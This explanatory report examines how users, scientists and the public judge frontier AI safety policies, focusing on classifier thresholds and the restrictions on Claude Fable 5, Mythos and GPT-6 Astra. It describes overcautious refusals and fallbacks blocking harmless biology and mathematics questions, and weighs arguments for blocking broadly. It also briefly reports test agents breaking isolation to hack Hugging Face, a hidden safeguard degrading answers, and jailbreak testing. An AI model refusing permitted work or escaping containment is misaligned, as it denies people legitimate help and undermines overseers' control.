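# How users, open-source developers and the public judge the safety policies of frontier AI companies

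## What AI safety policies are and where people meet them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. "Safety policy" is a loose name for the rules these companies publish about how they test their models, what customers may do with them, and how the models should behave.

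Most people encounter AI safety policies through their effects on products. A chatbot refuses a question, or a weaker model answers in place of the one they picked. A product comes out late, or only for approved customers. A model they liked is removed from the menu. Four kinds of document lie behind these events, and they differ a good deal in whom they bind.

### The documents

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and for what it will do when it finds them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. The frameworks usually set thresholds, which name a dangerous ability to test for and the protections the company plans to apply if a model has it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers models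 that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophe. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep filters on dangerous material, exemptions from those filters for trusted users, and bounties for outsiders who find ways around the filters.

OpenAI's counterpart is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has safeguards against the risk in place. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting this framework in August 2026. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, according to *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an unsigned overview from The AI Downside.

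Frameworks are mostly voluntary commitments by the companies that write them. Anthropic describes its own as voluntary. Since February 2026, it has also separated the steps it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry but cannot promise to take alone. This change weakened an earlier pledge to pause. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, can request external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, according to the policy's revision log (Anthropic, 2026). Governments have also begun to regulate this area. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its Preparedness Framework still covers what OpenAI does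 beyond the law.

A *usage policy* sets the rules for what customers may and may not do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits input to its products, including people who use another company's app that runs on Claude and may not know Claude is there. Unlike a framework, the policy is contractually binding, because it is part of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anthropic may warn a customer it suspects of a violation, or slow or end the customer's access. Some rules prohibit a use outright, such as designing weapons, while others set conditions on it. For example, a clinic that uses Claude to recommend treatments must have a qualified person review each recommendation before the patient relies on it, and must tell the patient that AI had a part in it.

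A *model specification* is a company's published description of how its model should behave. Anthropic's is called a constitution, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of 29 October 2026, announced a version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Much of the Spec deals with conflicting instructions, for which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command". OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within whatever room remains. For example, if a homework app's developer has told the model to stick to mathematics, a pupil who asks for film tips will probably not get any.

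Some rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are firmer than others. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that top-level rules can come only from the Spec itself, while users may explicitly override the lower "user-level" principles. He also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

A company tries to train its model to fit the model specification, but the training can fall short, so the specification doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. When OpenAI published the new version of its specification, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

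The last kind of document is the *system card*, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that a company publishes with a release. System cards are not binding, but they can serve as evidence, including evidence of a company's doubts. For example, Anthropic disclosed in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 that it was finding it harder to rule out that the models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

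### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose a security engineer asks Claude to write code that exploits a flaw in her company's server, so she can show her managers that the flaw is real. Anthropic's usage policy allows this because it exempts security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. But whether she gets the code depends on the *safeguards*, which are any measures that limit what a deployed model will do. The company can train these into the model or place them around it.

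Companies stack these measures so that one can catch what another misses. Anthropic's non-binding outline of its planned layers, from October 2024, is still a good guide to the general design. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also describes a layered approach. In such a system, the engineer's request would go through roughly these stages.

1. The system checks what sort of account she has. Most customers get the standard safeguards, and a customer whom the company has vetted may get looser ones.
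2. A *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted area, scores her prompt.
3. The model responds as its training has disposed it to. It might write the code, explain the flaw without a working exploit, ask whether she has permission, or refuse.
4. A second classifier scores the reply while the model is still producing it, so the system can cut an answer off partway.
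5. If either classifier flags something, the system can block the exchange. Or it can use a *fallback*, which means handing the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.
6. Slower checks run afterwards. In Anthropic's outline a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, and some hard cases go to human reviewers. These checks also look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that someone has crafted to get past the safeguards, so that the company can retrain its classifiers against them.

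The engineer's request was harmless, so the system makes a mistake if a safeguard flags it (a *false positive*) or the model itself declines it (an *over-refusal*). The remedies differ, because a company can adjust a classifier without retraining the model. But the engineer may be unable to tell which mistake occurred.

What she does learn depends on the message she sees, which may be a refusal in the model's usual conversational voice, a notice from the product, or word that a different model has answered. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules, and people in her position can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. Other messages are accusations and come with a penalty. When ChatGPT flags an attempt to obtain sexual material involving children, it removes the conversation, shows a warning and suspends the user's access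 for 24 hours, according to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* (November 2026). Repeat offenders can lose the account, and OpenAI may report them to the police. Claude can also end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, this is the main way Anthropic enforces its ban on needless cruelty toward its models, a ban that took effect on 12 November 2026.

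### Decisions that reach people without a request

Some of the most contested decisions are made before anyone types a prompt, or long after. One is whether to release a model at all. After internal safety tests, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October 2026, Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI did release its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model received this rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

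A company can also release a model only to some people. *Trusted access* is a programme that gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

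A developer can instead publish a model with *open weights*, which lets anyone download the model and run or alter it. The weights are the numbers (the parameters) that make up a trained model. Users can then run the model without the developer's classifiers, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People debating these releases often ask about the *marginal risk*, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

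Age limits are a cruder way to sort users. Anthropic sets its age requirements in its terms of service and has extra guidelines for products that serve minors. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* mentions in passing ChatGPT for Teens, a version of OpenAI's chatbot with parental controls.

*Model retirement* is the withdrawal of a model from a product or service. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users who had broken no rule lost a model that some of them had talked to every day.

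### Who reacts, and what they can see

Casual users see little beyond their own conversations. They cannot look up a classifier's score or find out whether the system would have answered the same question for someone else.

Professionals who rely on a model for their work, such as biologists, security testers and programmers, are better placed to notice a drop in quality and count how often their requests are blocked, because they send many similar requests and know what a good answer looks like. But they learn this only about their own field. A security tester's count, for example, doesn't show how the model handles medical questions.

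Open-source developers, who write software and models that others may inspect and modify, have only an ordinary customer's access to a closed model, but they can examine an open-weights model about as closely as they like. For example, they can run one prompt a thousand times, or remove the trained refusals and see how the model behaves without them.

Safety advocates, the researchers and campaigners who press for stronger protections, work largely from the published documents. Stelling and colleagues, for instance, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. Such a study can show what a company has committed to, but checking whether it keeps those commitments requires access to the company. A few outsiders now have some access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, announced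 that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure environment on its premises.

Company staff can see more than anyone else, including unreleased models, raw test results and incidents that have not reached the press. Anthropic gives its employees channels for reporting possible breaches of its scaling policy, and in 2026 it added an informal route for those who only have a question. Outsiders learn what staff know when the company publishes it or an employee speaks out.

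Many people in the wider public have never used these products. They learn about the policies from news reports, incidents, and what the companies and their critics say. Their views appear mostly in opinion surveys.

### Three gaps between claim and experience

When people in these groups complain that a company has not done what it claimed, they may mean quite different things.

They may mean that the company blocks more than it said it would. Biologists complained of this when Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, blocked work they considered legitimate. Anthropic does warn customers that a block does not prove a violation, so it has disclosed some of this overblocking in general terms. The remaining dispute is about how much of it there is.

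A company may prevent less than it said it would. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The test should have kept them isolated, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough, according to Business Today. ChatGPT users could not have noticed this from their conversations.

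Or they may mean that the system does something the company did not disclose to them. A *hidden safeguard* weakens or changes an answer without a refusal or notice to the user, who may well conclude that the model is bad at the task. Independent researchers objected to a hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

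## Why developers restrict first and loosen later

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards blocked almost every request about biology. Anthropic knew they would block harmless questions and deliberately released the model that way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why, and OpenAI reasoned similarly about hacking when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The argument has four premises.

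1. Some misuse of these models would be catastrophic, and nobody could undo it.
2. In some fields a harmful request looks much like a legitimate one.
3. A company can narrow a broad block later, but it cannot take back a dangerous capability that has leaked.
4. Without the broad block, the company would have to hold the model back from everyone.

If all four are true, it makes sense to block broadly at launch and narrow the block later, as long as harmless users lose little compared with the damage a catastrophe would do.

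### How well the premises hold up

Anthropic's evidence that misuse could be catastrophic comes mainly from its own assessments of its model Fable 5, which indicated that the model could give a weapon maker help they could not find anywhere else. Weaker evidence comes from US intelligence agencies, which judged in 2026 that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such states already have scientists and laboratories, so a model might speed up their work but isn't needed to begin it.

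The argument about irreversibility also applies better to biology than to hacking. Programmers can often fix a software flaw soon after they learn of it, but there is no comparable quick fix for a new pathogen. An attacker who finds the flaw first can still do lasting damage, so restrictions in cybersecurity give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers find them.

The difficulty of reading intent is the best supported of the four premises. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. In security, a criminal could use the same exploit an engineer writes to convince her managers. This difficulty justifies blocking virology or exploit-writing, which are *dual-use* (useful for both good and harm), but not a question about a blood test.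 Anthropic's August retuning cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, while the classifier still generally caught dual-use research. This suggests that most of the blocks at launch came from a crude classifier rather than ambiguous requests.

Anthropic can tighten the restrictions on a model that runs on its own servers at any time, but it cannot retrieve an exploit or a laboratory protocol that the model has already given out, or the model's weights if someone steals them. This difference matters less if other developers will soon offer the same capability without the block. Anthropic has warned that systems with similar hacking skills could be widely available within six to twelve months, including to malicious actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*. If that forecast is right, a restriction delays access by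 months. Software defenders can use that time to patch vulnerabilities, but it is harder to say how anyone would use it in biology.

Restrictions can also cause irreversible harm if they keep a defender from fixing a vulnerability that an attacker then exploits. Some security researchers say OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

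Anthropic has narrowed its blocks so far and has a commercial reason to, though a company that can narrow a block won't necessarily do it. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

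Anthropic estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months". For programmers, releasing it with the broad block was plainly better than waiting. The block left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, since they would not have had Fable 5 during the delay either, and in the meantime they got answers from an older model.

This argument is weaker against someone who asks why a broad block and a delay were the only options. Anthropic could have vetted biologists before launch and given them access on the first day. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said in June that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and had no clear timeline for a wider trusted-access programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic faced that choice only because it chose to launch before the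 vetting was ready.

### Where to set the threshold

A safety classifier gives each request a score, and the company chooses the score above which the system blocks. If the company lowers this threshold, the system blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake, but building one takes time, and until then the company can only reduce one kind by accepting more of the other.

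People who try to evade the classifier make it harder to block dangerous requests without also blocking harmless ones. Someone who wants help with a weapon will disguise the request as ordinary research, and the disguised version will tend to score lower than the plain one. To catch it, the company has to set the threshold lower than it would if everyone wrote honestly, which also catches harmless requests with similar scores. Anthropic calls this range of scores its safety margin and acknowledges that requests within it are very likely benign.

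Disguising a request gets it past a model's refusals often enough to matter. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

A low threshold can flag many harmless requests for each malicious one it catches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones, or 9.9 on average. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,990, or about 50,000. Only about one flag in 5,000 is correct, even though the classifier is fairly accurate, because harmless requests are so much more common.

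A flag is therefore very weak evidence that a user meant harm, and a company that banned people after one flag would almost always ban innocent users. But the block still reduces the number of malicious requests that get through from 10 to an average of 0.1.

Whether that is worth 50,000 mistakes depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false positive wastes one dollar's worth of a user's time, the block is worthwhile when stopping a malicious request prevents at least $5,050 of expected harm. A request with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $10 billion disaster has an expected harm of $10,000, so on these figures the block is worth having.

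It may still be too broad. Suppose the company could raise the threshold so that the same classifier caught 90% of malicious requests and flagged only 1% of harmless ones.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught, out of 10 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 50,000 | about 10,000 |
| Harmless flags for each malicious request caught | about 5,050 | about 1,110 |

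The low threshold catches 0.9 more malicious requests than the high one and flags 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 44,000 for each extra catch. At a dollar per flagged harmless request, each extra catch costs about $44,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected harm. In this example the company should have a block, but with the high threshold. If the chance of disaster were one in 100,000 instead, each catch would prevent $100,000 of expected harm and the low threshold would be better. Nobody has a good measurement of that chance, so people who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about the policy.

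The example also ignores the harm that can follow a blocked request. The user might get the same answer from another company's model, in which case the block prevents very little, or might reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, about 70 attempts would give even odds of getting through. Developers therefore look for patterns across many requests, as Anthropic's newest safeguards do, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A fallback, however, makes false positives less harmful, since the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

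### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general release. Instead, it gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had anything comparable to the model. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

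Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview was a jump in hacking ability. In the company's tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

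First reactions to Claude Mythos differed over who should hold such a tool. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, although it shut him out. He thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* put more emphasis on the risk of one company holding so much power. It quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project, and added that thieves had more reason to steal the model's weights.

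On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Later that month Anthropic released two versions of a successor model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Even this group lost access for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved and export controls ended, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

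### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

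OpenAI gave several reasons for it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that let it run commands on a computer after the computer's browser opened a web page.

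OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, with vetted defenders in an access tier called Daybreak Blue to follow. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it flagged as potentially high-risk. It warned everyone else to expect more friction than it intended in the long run, and said the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to security.

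In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were already seeing high refusal rates across frontier models. Others were more concerned about the restrictions ending. In SC Media's *OpenAI’s Astra restrictions are another warning shot for security teams*, Laura Ellis of the security company Arctic Wolf argued that such limits "will not last forever" and told organisations to prepare for attackers with the same abilities. Arctic Wolf sells help with that preparation, but Anthropic has made a similar forecast.

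### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

Willison concluded that the caution was probably warranted this time, but noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. It is easy to understand why people suspect such warnings are marketing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview, its first such report for a model it was not selling. OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical revenue stream (Fortune, 2026), and news that Astra can break into hardened systems reaches those same customers.

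The charge might mean that the companies exaggerate what the models can do. Willison checked Anthropic's claim that the model had found a 27-year-old bug that could crash any OpenBSD server. He found the patch, dated 25 March 2026, and confirmed that the surrounding code was that old, though this verifies only one bug out of thousands. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who said that AI-written security reports had recently gone from mostly junk to often good. Their remarks support the general trend, but they also suggest that models outside Project Glasswing could already find real flaws.

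Later results also indicate that AI models can find real software flaws. In a November report by two EU cybersecurity bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, software maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws that AI models had found and confirmed 95% of them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in router software and confirmed that the maker's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of Firefox. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, and the account of the EU report is OpenAI's, so none of this evidence is fully independent. Still, maintainers who have to fix the bugs have little reason to confirm false ones.

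It is much harder to show that the restrictions were necessary. A confirmed bug shows what a model can find, but none of these results tests whether a public release would have led to more attacks than repairs.

Marketing alone is unlikely to explain Anthropic's restrictions, although a company can believe in a danger and still enjoy the attention. A sceptic can point out that Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling Fable 5 in less than three months, and that Fable 5 also reroutes requests that look like attempts to copy it, which protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. But Anthropic had said from the start that wider release depended on safeguards, and Fable 5 came with them. It has kept the less restricted version from most customers ever since, and it charges the same standard price for both, so it isn't collecting a premium for scarcity. If publicity were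 the only aim, Anthropic could have dropped the restriction once the headlines had appeared.

### Since October 2026

Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos but has extended it to more people. On 6 October it opened its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos models, with three tiers of access, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Large customers outside the programme can now use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, but in late November Anthropic still offered the model itself only to vetted organisations.

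The public version has loosened too. Help Net Security reported that in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and about 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit-writing and most biology research.

OpenAI has widened access for institutions, including NATO and several European cyber agencies, and announced a $1 billion initiative to support professionals who protect infrastructure such as the power grid. But it also said that GPT-6 Cyber, which only selected customers can use, beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", which implies that Astra, the general model, was still refusing some of them.

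OpenAI told individual users that from 20 November they could no longer use Daybreak Blue through its API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model. Their keys would still work, but the usual refusals would return, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). They could keep the looser safeguards by working in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, or by moving to a business account.

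In the same email, OpenAI said it would start training its models on individuals' Daybreak Blue sessions, even for users who had turned training off. These sessions can contain unfixed flaws, and some researchers said they would leave the programme. OpenAI then promised an opt-out, and in November it told customers they could continue to opt out.

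## Why scientists and other users say safeguards block legitimate work

Anthropic's broad block on biology had little effect on most of its customers, who rarely ask about biology, but biologists lost nearly all use of the new model. Some of them complained loudly, and over the next few months Anthropic granted part of what they wanted.

### From launch to the August retuning

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its safety classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If a classifier flagged a request in the app, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. The API blocked flagged requests unless the programmer had switched on this fallback, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

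The cybersecurity classifier covered exploit-writing and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. The biology restrictions were less selective. Anthropic said in its launch post that Fable would pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

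To illustrate the second point, Anthropic described a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapy uses to carry genes into cells. It asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, the tier that includes Fable 5, beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic argues that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. It may be right, but the test involved a virus used in medicine, and Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

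Anthropic also reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This is reassuring about the average customer but is almost no evidence of how often biologists were affected. If 3% of all sessions concerned biology and every one of them fell back, the overall figure could still be above 95%. Anthropic published the figure on launch day, so it can hardly reflect how the public used the model.

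Users complained almost at once. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint described a screenshot in which Fable declined the request "Tell me about mitochondria." Other users said the model would not discuss ordinary mathematics or chemistry, or even analyse the documents Anthropic had published about it. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, found that Fable refused everything he typed. "I can't even say the word 'cancer'—or the word 'hello,'" he said.

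Fortune (2026) reported that the June backlash centred on a hidden safeguard against AI-development work, whereas the biology fallbacks came with a notice. The size of the backlash is therefore a poor measure of how many people had lost biology answers.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Most of those refusals were probably false positives, since people answering exam questions are not usually building weapons. The article also reports that Fable ranked at or near the top of the tests when Opus 4.8 served as a fallback and answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures. Programmers who had not enabled the fallback were, in effect, using a worse product than people using the app.

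On 12 June the US government issued an export control order, and Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist on Cremieux's blog. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* tied the ban to cybersecurity concerns, so it was not a response to the argument over biology. Still, scientists who had been complaining about weaker answers from Fable now had no access to it.

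Fable 5 returned around 1 July with the biology block still in place, and the complaints resumed. NDTV Profit (2026) collected screenshots in which the model declined to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or to list ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Unutmaz, who posted the cancer example, called the model "as useless as before". Some users claimed that Anthropic had weakened it after the government lifted its restrictions, but Unutmaz's description fits the record better, because Anthropic had been diverting most biology requests from the first day. Another post in the collection advertised its author's own free AI engine for questions about vaccines and "natural cures". Screenshots like these prove that the mistakes happened, but the people who post them choose the most absurd ones they can find.

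One of the July screenshots is weaker evidence against the safeguards than it seems. The user who asked about mitochondria still got a basic answer, along with a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message, and Opus 4.8 can explain mitochondria well. Users with hard questions lost the most, because the difference between Fable and an older model might decide whether the answer was useful, but that loss is difficult to show in a screenshot.

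On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had narrowed the biology block. It had revised the classifier's rules for separating allowed from restricted content, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Users could expect help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and healthcare professionals could expect more help with clinical tasks. By then Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

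Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked after the retuning. Anthropic admitted that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The retuning therefore removed most of the blocks people had ridiculed but kept most of those that working virologists and drug designers had complained about.

### What the 85% figure measures

The 85% fall in Anthropic's biology fallbacks covers all fallbacks, including those that Anthropic intended, so mistakes may not have fallen by 85%.

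Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old classifier produced 100 fallbacks, of which 90 were false positives and 10 were dual-use requests that Anthropic wanted to divert. An 85% cut leaves 15 fallbacks. If the new classifier still catches all 10 dual-use requests, false positives have fallen from 90 to 5, or by about 94%. But the total would also be 15 if the classifier now caught 7 dual-use requests, missed 3, and wrongly flagged 8 harmless ones. Users would be about equally pleased in both cases, although only the second would have made the model less safe.

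Readers can't tell these cases apart without knowing how often the new classifier misses harmful requests. The main text of the August announcement doesn't give that rate. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" could cover a wide range of miss rates.

Anthropic had disclosed more about its cybersecurity safeguards in June. One outside partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test. These results don't establish how often real attackers succeed,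 but they give readers some evidence about security to weigh against user convenience. Similar results for the retuned biology classifier would have made the 85% figure much more informative.

Such percentages are also hard to interpret because a company can cut its false positives either by making its classifier more accurate or by allowing something it used to forbid. Fable 5.1, released in September, involved both changes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of a 60% fall in cybersecurity false positives to letting users find software vulnerabilities with the model, though not write exploits for them. Security testers benefit from either change, but the new permission is not evidence of a more accurate classifier. The biology update, which began with rewritten rules, probably combined the two changes as well.

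### Lost research

The anonymous biologist whose essay Cremieux published objects to Anthropic's whole approach to safeguards. The biologist argues, among other things, that Anthropic could hold back the discovery of new treatments by restricting its own models and by encouraging governments to impose similar limits on everyone.

Anthropic's launch material strengthens the first half of this complaint. The company said that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and that nine of 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong candidates. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* told drug-industry readers that Anthropic claimed a big lead in drug discovery. Yet the public version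 sent most of these readers' questions to an Opus model, the class that Anthropic's scientists had usually rated lower. All these results come from Anthropic's own staff, and a promising candidate is still far from being a medicine. Still, Anthropic can't easily describe losing this advantage as a small inconvenience after advertising it.

Anthropic conceded at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. It said that some biomedical researchers and companies would get the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards "in the coming weeks". In August it was still describing that access as a commitment.

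By November, safeguards had become less of a hindrance to at least some scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for the public Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. It attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. A researcher whose work resembles that test loses very little by using the public model. For protein design, however, Anthropic lists a score for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable, so readers can't make the same comparison in one of the fields where the safeguards matter most.

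One argument in the biologist's essay weakens its complaint. The biologist criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for supposing that more intelligence will greatly speed up medicine, and argues that biology is slow because it requires experiments on real organisms, which reasoning cannot replace. If that is right, a biologist who has to use a slightly weaker model loses less than the essay suggests. Someone trying to make a weapon would also gain less from the model, because they face the same slow experiments. Anthropic's position is at least consistent, since it thinks both the benefit and the danger are large. The biologist could reply that models will become far more useful once they can direct laboratory work, and that the real loss would come from rules that stop this development. That is a reasonable worry about the next few decades, but it applies more to future rules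 than to Fable's fallback, which Anthropic narrowed in August and kept for dual-use research.

### Whether the danger is real enough

The same essay argues that Anthropic has not shown that current models make mass murder easier than other technologies do. The author says all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a particular technology must show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits, not just that it could conceivably cause a catastrophe.

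This demand is fair, but the gene-therapy test described above does not meet it. In September, Anthropic offered a different kind of evidence in a threat report on misuse of its models. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) says the report described five cases of dual-use biological work between late 2025 and mid-2026. In one, a user at a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for a project that aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from.

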